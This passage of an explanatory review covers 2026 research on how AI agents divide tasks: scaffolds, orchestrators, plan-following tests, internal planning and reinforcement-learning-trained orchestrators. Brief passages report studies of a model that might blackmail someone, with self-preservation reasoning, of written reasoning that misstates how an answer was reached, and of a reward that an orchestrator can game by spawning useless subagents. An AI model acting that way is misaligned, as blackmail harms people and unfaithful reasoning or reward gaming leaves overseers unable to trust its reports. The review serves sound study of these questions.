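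Plans helped by 13.0 points on the more complex tasks and by 2.1 on the simpler ones. One would expect this difference if the plans contributed to the decomposition, but Zhang and colleagues present it as exploratory. The overall effect isn't very secure either. Its interval includes zero if either DeepSeek or Qwen is left out, and no single model's gain is statistically significant after correction for the number of models.

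In another condition, the models wrote their own plans. Qwen did 17 points better with its own plan than with shuffled words, and about as well as with the prewritten plan. For Qwen, a scaffold that required a plan may have been enough, regardless of who wrote the plan. The other three models appeared to do somewhat worse with their own plans than with the prewritten ones, but the differences were uncertain.

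One weakness is that nobody recorded what whoever wrote the plans knew at the time. If the writer had seen the correct sequence of actions, the plans may have included part of the answer, and the result would show only that being told the answer helps. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation assumes the plans used only information available before the task began.

Another experiment in the same study suggests how much scores can vary by chance. One version of the scaffold added only a check that ran after the agent had finished, too late to change the outcome. Yet on the tasks that altered the store's records, its success rate was about 6.6 points higher than the basic scaffold's. Zhang and colleagues recognise that the check can't have caused the difference. In effect, they had run the same agent twice and found a gap almost as large as the benefit of planning. The two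 experiments used different samples, so this doesn't cancel the planning result, but it is a good reason to replicate it.

That experiment also shows that a component's benefit when tested alone may not carry over to a larger scaffold. Agents with a prewritten plan succeeded in 48.1% of runs, compared with 37.9% for the basic scaffold. A scaffold that combined such plans with memory, repair, tool rules and a final check succeeded in only 35.9%. The last figure comes from fewer runs, but in matched comparisons on the record-changing tasks, the full combination also did slightly worse than the basic scaffold.

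### The same scaffold with different orchestrators

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did the reverse of Zhang and colleagues and varied only the model that writes the plan. In its scaffold, this model is the orchestrator, which divides a task, creates subagents, chooses a model for each one and combines their results. The scaffold and the selection of models available for subagents stayed the same.

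The orchestrator couldn't use tools or answer the question directly, and the scaffold hid part of the task's material from it. These restrictions were meant to stop a knowledgeable orchestrator from solving the task itself. The benchmark has 400 problems of eight kinds, including downloading a batch of files, solving difficult mathematics problems and tracing the cause of a computer failure. The table shows some of the scores, with one model working alone for comparison.

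| Orchestrator | Batch download | Mathematics | Failure tracing | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.8 | 83.0 | 10.0 | 50.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5 | 60.0 | 5.5 | 43.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.3 | 44.0 | 2.0 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 21.7 | 69.0 | 0.0 | 25.2 |
| None (Claude Haiku 4.5 alone) | 40.1 | 31.6 | 3.2 | 23.8 |

Replacing the weakest orchestrator, Qwen3-30B, with the strongest, GPT-5.4, doubled the average score. The scaffold required every orchestrator to divide the work, so it can't explain the difference. This is fairly strong evidence that the quality of orchestration depends on the model.

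Orchestration involves more than decomposition, however. A good division of the task doesn't help if the orchestrator gives a part to the wrong subagent or combines the results badly. Gao and colleagues had a language model rate each stage separately, and it consistently rated combining the results lower than dividing or assigning the work. Some of GPT-5.4's lead may therefore come from how it combined the results. The ranking of the models also varied by task. Qwen3-30B beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 at mathematics, which Gao and colleagues had chosen as a test of decomposition.

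The benchmark is less informative about what the scaffold adds. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only model with scores both as an orchestrator and alone. Its average rose from 23.8 to 33.1 when it could direct subagents, but its scores on batch downloads and tracing failures fell. The subagents could run on models other than Haiku, so the improvement can't be attributed to the division of work alone. GPT-5.4, the strongest orchestrator, has no scores for working alone, so the results don't show whether it needed subagents.

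### Where the sixfold figure comes from

Jung and Son begin with the claim that changing the scaffold around a fixed model can change its performance by as much as six times. In one place, their only citation for this figure is a blog post, Can Bölük's *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (2026), which contains a tenfold difference but no sixfold one.

Bölük compared three ways for a model to edit a file. In the one he invented, each line has a short tag, and the model gives the tag of the line to change instead of copying the old text. Changing the edit format raised Grok Code Fast 1's score from 6.7% to 68.3%. The model could evidently work out fixes for many of the bugs but couldn't express them in the form the original tool required.

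This large effect has almost nothing to do with decomposition. Bölük made the bugs by introducing small errors into working code, and his example of a task description names the file, the function and the missing statement to restore. The model was therefore told what to repair, and the edit format enabled it to make the change.

The opening sentence of *Meta-Harness* (Lee and colleagues) also gives the sixfold figure, citing *SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *SWE-Bench Mobile* tested coding agents on 50 tasks from the development of a large social media app. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 12% of them in the code editor Cursor and 2% in OpenCode, a sixfold difference.

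With 50 tasks, 12% is six tasks and 2% is one. If both scaffolds were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in nine. This gap is also the largest that Tian and colleagues found for any model, and the largest of several noisy differences is likely to overstate the true one. The best result in OpenCode was 8%, with a different model.

The scoring adds to the uncertainty because the tests examined the text of the proposed changes without compiling or running the app. A working solution could fail if it didn't contain what the tests looked for. More than half the failures involved missing feature flags, settings that let a company turn a new feature on or off. An agent might leave out a flag because it divided the task badly or because it didn't know the company wanted one.

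Scaffolds can have large effects, as the edit formats show. But the sixfold figure amounts to five tasks on one benchmark, and we can't tell from it which part of the scaffold made the difference.

### When the difference is memory

A more recent comparison found a much larger absolute gap. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in another.

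These are each scaffold's best scores, and they come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the highest setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. Two settings lower, where the second scaffold did best, they were 54.8% and 99.9%.

The two scaffolds differ in what they preserve from one call to the next. ARC Prize's Standard scaffold keeps only the notes the model writes. Its Provider Adapter scaffold also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and compresses the history when it gets too long. As ARC Prize describes them, neither scaffold divides the game into stages or suggests what to do first.

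Suppose the model infers that it has to move a block before it can open a gate. In the Standard scaffold, it may have to infer this again later if it didn't write it down. Provider Adapter keeps the earlier reasoning available. The scaffold can therefore affect whether the model retains or reaches a subgoal without contributing anything to the subgoal's content.

The notes in the Standard scaffold show that Astra made its own plans. It invented a compact notation for each game and used it to record ordered steps, such as a series of changes to the lengths of two moving parts. Its success in completing these subgoals, however, depended heavily on the scaffold's memory.

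It would also be misleading to give memory a fixed share of the credit. Depending on the amount of reasoning, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard scaffold, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% in Provider Adapter. Testing only the Standard scaffold would therefore suggest that the amount of reasoning matters a great deal, even though it made little difference in Provider Adapter.

OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model did far better when the scaffold retained its reasoning and compressed long histories. With these settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that its model was better than its official score suggested,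 but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra make OpenAI's explanation credible.

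## Does the plan a model writes determine what it does?

Astra wrote ordered steps in its notes on ARC-AGI-3, but a written plan only shows where decomposition happens if the agent's later actions depend on it. If a coding agent writes, "Reproduce the missing row, correct the loop, run the tests", and then does those three things in that order, there are at least three explanations for the match.

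The written plan may guide the agent. At each step, the model reads the plan, works out which items are done and does the next one. The plan may instead reflect a decomposition that the network had already computed, in which case the model would have taken the same actions without writing it down. Or the model may write a plan because the prompt calls for one, while something else, such as the latest tool result, determines each action.

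A researcher can test whether a written plan guides an agent by editing the plan. Comparing the plan with the actions isn't enough, because they also match when the plan only reports steps the model has already settled on internally. If the plan lists "reproduce the bug" first, the researcher can move "correct the loop" to the top. If the agent then starts with the loop, the text is guiding it. If it still reproduces the bug first, the plan either reports an internal decision or has no connection to the actions. To distinguish these, the researcher has to find how the model divides the task internally before it writes the plan, alter that division, and see whether both the plan and the actions change. More than one explanation can be true of the same plan, since a model might settle its first step internally and depend on the text for its fifth.

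### Editing and deleting plans

Yao and colleagues tried an edit of this kind in 2022, in the failing household game mentioned earlier. A person removed a false sentence from one of the agent's thoughts and added hints to another thought six steps later, and the agent completed the task. This shows that changing text in the context can change what an agent does. It is weaker evidence that the agent's own plan had been determining its actions, because the hints contained the person's knowledge and nobody tested the two edits separately.

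*Breaking the Chain* (2026) describes a more controlled test. A model writes an intermediate result, such as a checklist, and a decision that a fixed rule can compute from it. Researchers alter the checklist so that the rule gives a different decision, then check whether the model's decision changes to match. Agents' plans are harder to test this way because no fixed rule connects a step such as "correct the loop" to a particular command.

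Deleting a plan is simpler. The placebo thoughts that Verma and colleagues used came close to this, but they replaced the thoughts in the exemplars and left the model free to write its own during the game. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, removed the plan itself. Early in each ALFWorld game, they had Llama-3.1-70B write a step-by-step plan. They later replayed the same actions and observations without the plan or the request for it, and compared the network's internal activations just before each action:

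contrast = 1 − cos(**h**_A, **h**_B),

where **h**_A is the activation vector with the plan in the context and **h**_B the vector without it. A contrast of zero means that the two vectors point in the same direction.

Over 80 games, the average contrast was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. A smaller Llama model showed a similar drop. The drop may understate the plan's later influence, because the replay without the plan still included the first action and its accompanying thought, both of which the model wrote with the plan in view. If that thought mentioned taking an egg to the microwave, part of the plan was back in the context. The histories with and without the plan also differed in length and layout, which may explain some of the contrast at the first action. In a small exploratory test on Qwen3-32B, the contrast grew over the run.

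Mehta and Datta also discarded whatever the model wrote when it didn't have the plan, so the replays don't show whether it would have acted differently. They separately tested how deleting older messages during the game affected success. The agent won 56.7% of games with its full history and 22.0% when the scaffold kept only the system prompt and the four latest messages. When the scaffold also kept the plan, the agent won 20.7%, or two fewer games out of 150. The agent evidently needed more than its plan, most likely a record of what it had already seen and done, so that it could tell which steps it had finished.

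### Do coding agents follow a plan in the prompt?

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) compared plans with actions in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, using four models. The plan came from the scaffold's prompt, which tells the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. In other conditions, the researchers removed the plan, dropped or added a phase, changed the order, or repeated the plan every five steps. The study therefore tests whether a coding agent follows a plan it is given, rather than one it wrote itself.

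They labelled each action with a phase and measured plan compliance as

*PC* = (*PPC* × *POC* × *PPF*)^(1/3).

*PPC* is the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run, *POC* is the share that first appear in the right relative order, and *PPF* falls if the agent does things outside the plan. An agent that found the export code, edited it and submitted the change without testing anything would score 0.5, 0.5 and 1, or 0.63 overall. That score is generous for an agent that skipped half the plan, so a middling average can hide serious departures.

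The results with altered plans are more informative than the averages. When the prompt put patching before reproduction, Devstral-small, a model specialised in coding, still tended to reproduce the bug first. Even with no plan, most of its runs followed the standard four phases. For this model, the plan in the prompt largely describes a routine already in the weights. DeepSeek-V3 often did patch first under the reordered plan, but it also tended to go straight from finding the code to patching it when it had no plan, so the instruction may have had little effect.

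Even so, all four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan, and DeepSeek-R1 fixed far fewer, even though it had followed the plan least. Repeating the plan every five steps raised success for every model. A plan can apparently help an agent that doesn't carry it out step by step, perhaps by keeping it from submitting the first patch it writes.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that an incomplete plan is worse than no plan, but some of the harm they found had little to do with planning. When they dropped the reproduction phase, DeepSeek-R1 wrote tool calls in the wrong format on 349 problems, and many of those runs ended early.

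Low compliance with a plan can be reasonable. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, which is a sensible way to decide how finely to split a task. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 fixed bugs more often in runs that followed the plan, but the other two models showed no clear relationship between compliance and success.

Instructions users write for their own projects have a similarly uneven effect. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria et al., 2026) found that coding agents follow the measurable instructions in context files more often than not, but that some instructions have almost no effect.

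Models don't reliably follow plans they write themselves, either. In the experiments by Oota and colleagues described earlier, agents often departed from a model-written plan that they received only as text. Some departures were probably sensible revisions, but success rose when code enforced the plan, so others were probably mistakes. Even a high rate of agreement wouldn't have shown that the plan determined the actions, since the same weights produce both, and the two could match even if the written plan had no effect.

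### Planning a rhyme before writing the line

Researchers can sometimes find a plan inside the network before any of it appears in the text. The best-known example is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku replied, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only at the end of the second line. Instead, they found internal activity representing possible rhymes at the break between the two lines.

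They then altered that activity, which changed both the rhyming word and the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use this result to define two conditions for planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write a context that fits the word. A model that writes "an" because it is about to write "accountant" meets both conditions.

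Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The largest handled "a" and "an" well, and altering its internal representation of the coming noun changed its choice of article. The models had more trouble with rhyming couplets. When the researchers pushed the larger models towards a new rhyme, the models produced it about 40% of the time, but the words they wrote before it didn't make it any easier to reach, so they had chosen the rhyme without planning the rest of the line around it.

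Reading a model's activations isn't enough to show what determines its output, because they can contain information that has almost no effect. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in three families of models. But altering that activity affected the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. The others kept drawing on the word at the end of the first line.

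### How far is a rhyme from a subgoal?

A planned rhyme is one word, usually less than a line away, and no new information arrives before the model writes it. A subgoal such as "reproduce the missing row" is an outcome that many different commands could bring about. It may take several model calls, someone or something has to judge when it is done, and a tool result may make it pointless. An unwritten plan doesn't survive from one call to the next, so the model has to work it out again from the context.

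Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to a subgoal in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. Their prompts listed two to four small programming tasks, such as checking a list for palindromes, and Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B wrote code for them in order. The researchers identified 122 attention heads, components that bring information from earlier text to the current position, whose combined output represented the next task. They inserted this output into a separate run of the model, without the original prompt, and had the model describe the task in words. The description was right about 60% of the time when the output came from the end of the preceding line, and over 90% of the time when it came from three tokens before the code for the task began.

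When the researchers took the same output from a Python program and inserted it into a C++ one, the model also usually carried out the same task in C++, with different code. The representation therefore specifies an aim rather than particular words, so it is much closer to a subgoal than a rhyme is.

A model of this type can't pass an internal state from token to token indefinitely, because each handover uses up one of its layers. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model instead repeatedly reads the task list, compares it with the code written so far and picks out what remains. To test this, they made a larger set of 250 heads read the list from a different prompt, and the model wrote code for the next task on that list about 94% of the time. In another test, they replaced the signals that seem to track progress, and the model skipped to the predicted task in about 57% of cases, compared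 with about 3% when they altered random heads.

In this experiment, the written list clearly guides the model. But people had already divided the work, so the results explain how a model selects the next subgoal from a list, but not how it would write one. The model may well read a list it wrote itself in the same way, since that list would also be text in the context, but the experiment didn't test this.

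Evidence of longer plans inside language models is thinner. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports on predicting GPT-OSS-20B's moves in a navigation task from its activations. A simple predictor got the next move right 45.5% of the time before the model wrote any reasoning and 50.6% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. The activations therefore seem to contain some of the decision before the model writes its reasoning. The best predictor got all five of the next moves right only 7.3% of the time. Guessing would get them right 0.1% of the time, but common sequences, such as several moves in the same direction, could account for some of the difference.

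Neural networks can hold longer plans without putting them into words. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a game-playing agent that forms plans internally. Researchers could alter these plans so that the agent formed and carried out worse ones. Unlike a language model, which has to rely on its context, this agent has an internal memory that carries over from one step to the next.

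### Does written reasoning reflect the computation?

Many current models write out long reasoning before they act, but this reasoning can be a misleading record of how they divided the task. According to a reader's comment on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Claude settled on the final number first in a maths example from Anthropic's research, and then worked out steps that would lead to it. The steps look like a decomposition that produced the answer, even though Claude worked them out afterwards.

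*Thought Branches* (2025) examines which sentences in a model's reasoning affect its decision, using scenarios in which the model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Sentences about self-preservation had little effect on what the model did, although a reader might easily take them for its motive.

The same study also found that hand edits can be a poor test of whether a model's reasoning affects its decision. Replacing a sentence with one the researchers had written barely changed the decision on average. The effects were much larger when the model generated the replacement at that point in its reasoning, and for some kinds of sentence blackmail stopped completely. The model may treat a sentence that doesn't fit as an error and correct for it. So an agent that ignores a hand-edited plan could still have been following the original.

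These results come from a maths problem and some moral dilemmas, where a model can reach its answer in one stretch of writing. They don't show that the plans of coding agents are equally unreliable. A long code repair depends on file contents and test results that the model hasn't seen when it starts, so it can't decide every step in advance and then write a plan to justify them.

### What this means for the model and the scaffold

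If a plan guides the agent, the context that holds it is part of the mechanism that divides the task, and a person who edits the plan changes the decomposition. Even if the model wrote every item, the agent depends on the scaffold to keep the plan and the record of progress where the model can read them.

If the plan only describes what the model would do anyway, the task decomposition happens in the model's weights. Deleting the plan would then have little effect on the agent's performance, and the same model should divide the task in much the same way in a scaffold that never asks for a plan. Devstral-small's repair routine is fairly close to this case. A plan with no effect on behavior would not show where the division happens, so researchers would have to infer the subgoals from the agent's actions.

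For most agents, the written plan probably has more effect on what the model does in long tasks than in short ones. A model can work out a familiar four-step bug fix again at every call, so it may not need to read its own plan. That would be much harder in a job like the Bun port, where the model would need a record of which files it had already translated.

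## What changes when models are trained by reinforcement learning to act as agents?

Devstral-small's habit of reproducing bugs before patching them was probably already in its weights. Reinforcement learning (RL), which makes behaviour more likely when it has led to a reward, is one way a model can acquire such a habit. A model can learn how to divide a task from its own successes and failures, without anyone writing down the right division, but the people who design the training still greatly influence the result.

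### Four attempts at one bug

To train an agent by reinforcement learning, developers run the model inside a scaffold on tasks whose results they can check. A program gives each complete attempt, called a rollout, a reward, for instance by running a software project's tests. A training algorithm then uses the reward to adjust the model's weights. The scaffold's code and prompts stay the same, so whatever the agent learns is stored in the weights.

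Suppose the model tries to repair the export function four times. In two rollouts, it first writes a test that exports three rows, then traces the fault and fixes it. Both pass, for a reward of 1. In the other two, it edits the loop straight away and fails, for a reward of 0. A common algorithm called GRPO compares each reward with the others in the group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − μ) / σ,

where *r*ᵢ is the reward for rollout *i*, and μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Both are 0.5 here, so the successful rollouts have an "advantage" *A* of +1 and the failures −1. Leaving out some safeguards, the update moves the weights in the direction

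Σᵢ *A*ᵢ ∇ log π(*y*ᵢ | *x*),

where π(*y*ᵢ | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to the text it wrote in rollout *i*, given the task *x* and the tool results along the way. The text of the successful rollouts becomes more likely, including the sentence "First I'll add a test that exports three rows". Nobody labelled that subgoal as correct, or even marked it as a subgoal.

The same advantage applies to everything the model wrote in a rollout. If a successful run included a pointless look at the README file, training makes that more likely too. A pattern across four rollouts can also be due to chance. If starting with a test made no difference and two of the four passed by luck, there would still be a one in six chance that they were the two that started with a test. Training needs many tasks for such coincidences to cancel out.

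If all four rollouts start editing immediately and fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This kind of training can only strengthen ways of dividing a task that the model already tries sometimes, although many small updates may add up to plans it would rarely have written before. It also can't teach a model to choose the order of work when code already sets that order, as in Nvidia's training with Agentless.

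The original ReAct study included a forerunner of this method. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 ReAct runs that had ended in correct answers. On HotpotQA, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 540-billion-parameter model. The smaller models imitated successful runs and learned nothing from failures. The agent that produced these runs had human-written examples in its prompt, so people's ways of dividing a question passed from the prompt into the smaller models' weights.

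### How Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 to share out work

RL can also train an orchestrator. Gao and colleagues found that a better orchestrator could double a system's average score without any change to the scaffold. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to train a better orchestrator, as it explains in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), its technical report on the model of that name.

Moonshot gave the orchestrator tools for creating subagents and handing them tasks, then trained only the orchestrator. The subagents ran on fixed, earlier versions of the model, and the algorithm treated their reports like any other tool result. Moonshot froze the subagents because it would be hard to work out which of them to reward from the final answer alone, since some may fail even when the answer is correct or succeed when it is wrong. Training everything together was also liable to be unstable.

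The reward has three terms:

*r* = λ₁*r*(parallel) + λ₂*r*(finish) + *r*(perf).

The last term, *r*(perf), measures whether the system solved the task and how well. Training on this term alone often led to what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does all the work itself. Once every rollout in a group does that, the algorithm can't compare them with an attempt that divided the task. The term *r*(parallel) therefore gives a bonus for creating subagents.

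An orchestrator can collect that bonus by creating subagents that do nothing useful, so Moonshot added *r*(finish), which rewards the share of subagents that complete their subtasks. This only partly solves the problem, because a pointless subtask may be very easy to complete. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that by the end of training only the result was rewarded.

Moonshot also limited the length of each attempt, but in a way that favours parallel work. It counts "critical steps":

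critical steps = Σₜ (*S*ₜ + maxᵢ *S*ₜ,ᵢ),

where *S*ₜ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage *t*, and *S*ₜ,ᵢ is the number taken by subagent *i* in that stage. Only the slowest subagent in each stage counts. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to create three subagents, which need 10, 6 and 4 steps, and one more step to combine their results. The total is 2 + 10 = 12 critical steps, although the system took 22 steps altogether.

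The measure also affects which divisions are worth making. If the orchestrator splits the 10-step subtask into two parallel halves, the total falls to 8. Splitting the 4-step subtask does not change the total, because the other subagents are still working.

According to the Kimi announcement, the trained model can direct up to 100 subagents over 1,500 coordinated steps without predefined roles. The technical report compares this arrangement, called Agent Swarm, with the same model working alone.

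| Benchmark | K2.5 alone | K2.5 with Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard web research) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (broad web research) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own swarm benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the swarm also reached a given score three to four and a half times faster.

These results don't show how much the training helped, because the comparison is with a single agent, not with an untrained orchestrator that had the same subagents. Some of the improvement may come from having several contexts to work in. K2.5 alone scored 74.9 on BrowseComp when the scaffold discarded old history each time the context filled up, so this crude rule achieved about four-fifths of the swarm's gain without any subagents. Moonshot's own benchmark also overlaps with the training tasks, since both include batch downloads and reading large sets of documents.

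The training curves are better evidence that RL changed how the model divides tasks, because accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together. But for part of the training, Moonshot also rewarded the model for creating subagents, so some of the rise in parallel work came from that bonus.

Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, calls Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator but cautions that nobody has independently reproduced the company's figures. The survey separates five decisions an orchestrator makes: when to create a subagent, which agent to give the work to, how to communicate, how to combine results, and when to stop. Zhang found no RL method explicitly aimed at deciding when to stop among the 84 works collected by May 2026, even though BabyAGI and other early agents had so much trouble with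 it.

### How E³-Orch compares one decision with another

In the four-rollout example, the algorithm can't determine whether a run succeeded because of its first subgoal or because of something twenty steps later. *E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by going back to a decision and trying alternatives from the same point.

In each round, their orchestrator writes a milestone, which is one intermediate objective, and then a plan for reaching it. The plan divides the milestone into subtasks, lists their dependencies, and assigns each subtask to another model, called an executor. For the export bug, the milestone might be to reproduce the missing row. Executors could make a small spreadsheet and find the export command in parallel, but running the export would have to wait for both. After each round, the orchestrator receives a summary of the results and either writes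 another milestone or declares the task solved. As in K2.5, training changes only the orchestrator's weights.

During training, the algorithm picks a milestone or plan from an earlier rollout, keeps everything before it, has the orchestrator write a replacement, and continues the task from there. With the published settings, each task starts with two rollouts and can add up to 16 more branches. If, from the same point, branches that start by reproducing the bug usually succeed and branches that start by editing usually fail, that choice is much more likely to be the cause.

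A decision with *k* successes in *n* later attempts gets the reward

*R* = P(ψ₁ > ψ₀), with ψ₁ ~ Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1) and ψ₀ ~ Beta(1, *n* + 1).

Here ψ₁ is an estimate of the decision's true success rate, and ψ₀ is the estimate for a decision that failed in all *n* attempts. The reward is the probability that ψ₁ is higher than ψ₀. One success in one attempt gives 0.83 and four in four give 0.996, whereas a plain success rate would treat them as equal. A decision with no successes gets 0.5. Oddly, two successes in four attempts give 0.92, more than one in one, because the reward measures confidence that a decision is better than one that failed every time. Using the plain success rate instead lowered scores by 1.7 to 3.3 points.

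A smaller reward favours decisions that lead to runs that use fewer resources than the alternatives, and another favours milestones and plans that are correctly formatted and can be carried out. Replacing the branches with ordinary separate rollouts lowered average scores by 3.5 points in mathematics, 4.2 points on household and shopping tasks, and 4.2 points on research questions.

### How ParaAgent grades the plan itself

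*ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a single agent to find and use unfamiliar tools. The agent alternates between searching a library for tools and running the ones it has found, and it writes a plan for each phase. Each plan for running tools lists the tools, states which ones need another's output, and orders them so that independent tools run at the same time.

The model first learns to imitate example runs produced by a team of five model-based agents, including a planner and a critic. In these runs, the critic judges whether the evidence so far is sufficient, and its judgement guides the move to the next phase. The trained model has to make that decision without the critic. RL then rewards correct format, the plan in each phase and the final result.

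The plan's reward, averaged over the phases, is

*g* · *L*₁(*w*₁ + *w*₂*L*₂ + *w*₃*L*₃ + *w*₄*L*₄),

where the *w*s are fixed weights. *L*₁ is 1 if the plan uses only tools that the agent has found, *L*₂ is 1 if it states the right dependencies, and *L*₃ is 1 if the order respects them. *L*₄ is the share of scheduled tools that the agent ran successfully once they were ready. The factor *g* depends on the final answer and lies between 0 and 1, so a perfect plan that leads to a worthless answer earns nothing.

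"The right dependencies" come from a graph that Yue and colleagues built in advance, with 50,011 tools and 147,503 links between them. Three language models voted on whether each tool depended on another, and a fourth broke ties. If a flight-booking tool needs an airport code, the graph should link it to the tool that looks up codes, and a plan that omits this link loses part of the reward.

In the four-rollout example, nobody had decided what a good division looked like. ParaAgent's reward does specify part of this in detail, and the specification came from other models.

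| | Kimi K2.5 | E³-Orch | ParaAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What RL trains | The orchestrator | The orchestrator | The whole agent |
| How it credits a decision | By the result of the whole rollout, plus early bonuses | By comparing branches from the same point | By scoring format, plans and results separately |
| What it rewards besides the result | Creating subagents and finishing subtasks, until both bonuses fade | Valid plans and low cost | Plans that match the dependency graph, and use of the expected tools |

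Yue and colleagues report that a version with 4 billion parameters had the highest average success on two tool-use benchmarks, ahead of systems built on OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1. Its training tasks included the training set of one of the benchmarks, which gave it an advantage over those systems. The result is good evidence that a small model can learn this way of working, but weaker evidence that it divides unfamiliar tasks better than a large one.

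### Do trained orchestrators beat prompted ones?

Liu and colleagues compared E³-Orch with several other systems, using the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the orchestrator in every system that needed one. One of them, MAS-Zero, relies on prompts to divide each task, criticise the results and revise the division. The table gives some of the scores, first with executors running on the Qwen model and then with executors running on GPT-5-mini.

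| System | Orchestrator | ALFWorld, Qwen | GAIA, Qwen | ALFWorld, GPT-5-mini | GAIA, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | None | 31.2 | 3.1 | 87.1 | 29.1 |
| MAS-Zero | Prompted | 58.2 | 11.5 | 90.2 | 33.5 |
| MasRouter | Trained | 63.1 | 15.1 | 88.9 | 31.2 |
| AgentFlow | Trained | 65.6 | 16.2 | 93.2 | 42.4 |
| E³-Orch | Trained | 70.2 | 20.5 | 95.1 | 45.7 |

E³-Orch had the highest score in every column. Its lead over MAS-Zero on GAIA is more interesting because its training included ALFWorld games but no GAIA questions. On ALFWorld, its lead over a plain ReAct agent shrank from 39 points to 8 with GPT-5-mini as the executor, so dividing household tasks well seems to matter less when the executor is competent. On GAIA, the lead stayed at about 17 points.

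Training doesn't guarantee an improvement, since MasRouter did slightly worse than the prompted system with GPT-5-mini. The systems also differ in their scaffolds. MAS-Zero has no milestones, for example, so its gap to E³-Orch combines the effects of scaffold and training.

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison in *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, where they trained a team without an orchestrator. Three agents, the Logger, the Miner and the Smith, had to make an iron pickaxe in the game Minecraft, starting with nothing. On each turn, every agent makes a bid, and the highest bidder chooses the next subgoal by writing an instruction such as "craft a crafting table". A separate controller, which the training doesn't change, carries out the instruction.

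To train the bidding, Xu and colleagues went back to turns where more than one agent had wanted to act, gave the turn to the runner-up and continued from there. Training then made the bid that led to the better outcome more likely. This resembles the branching in E³-Orch, applied here to the choice of agent. They could also test the training of the bidding and of the actions separately, by combining the trained or starting version of one with the trained or starting version of the other.

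| | Starting actions | Trained actions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting bids | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| Trained bids | 21.5 | 41.5 |

In the same scaffold, training the bids raised the average game reward over 32 worlds by 6.1 points with the starting actions and by 14.3 points with the trained ones. Learning whose turn it is therefore helped more once the agents had learned better actions. With standard errors of four to six points, the sizes of these gains are uncertain.

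RL changed the order of work without anyone programming the change. At the 120th decision in a game, the Logger acted about 80% of the time before RL and 45% afterwards, while the Miner's share rose from about 10% to 40%. This change is sensible because wood matters mostly at the start of the job.

### What the designers still decide

Designers can influence how a model divides a task without specifying the division themselves. Moonshot created training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits on steps and tool calls, such as searching many independent sources or downloading large numbers of files. The prompts never told the orchestrator to work in parallel, but an orchestrator that split the work was more likely to finish and receive the reward. The same algorithm might have taught the model to split work much less often if the tasks had been, for example, fixing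 bugs in which each discovery determines the next step.

A reward for low cost also affects how a model learns to organise work. When Liu and colleagues trained E³-Orch without one, it learned a more wasteful approach. Its executors used between 24% and 82% more tokens, weighted by price, and its performance fell only slightly.

The scaffold used in training also matters. In another version of E³-Orch, Liu and colleagues removed the milestones and trained the orchestrator to plan each whole task at once. Scores fell by 6.0 points in mathematics, 5.8 in household and shopping tasks and 3.9 in research. In the first two areas, scores fell more than when they replaced the branching rollouts with ordinary ones. Training did not remove the need for people to design the orchestrator to work one milestone at a time.

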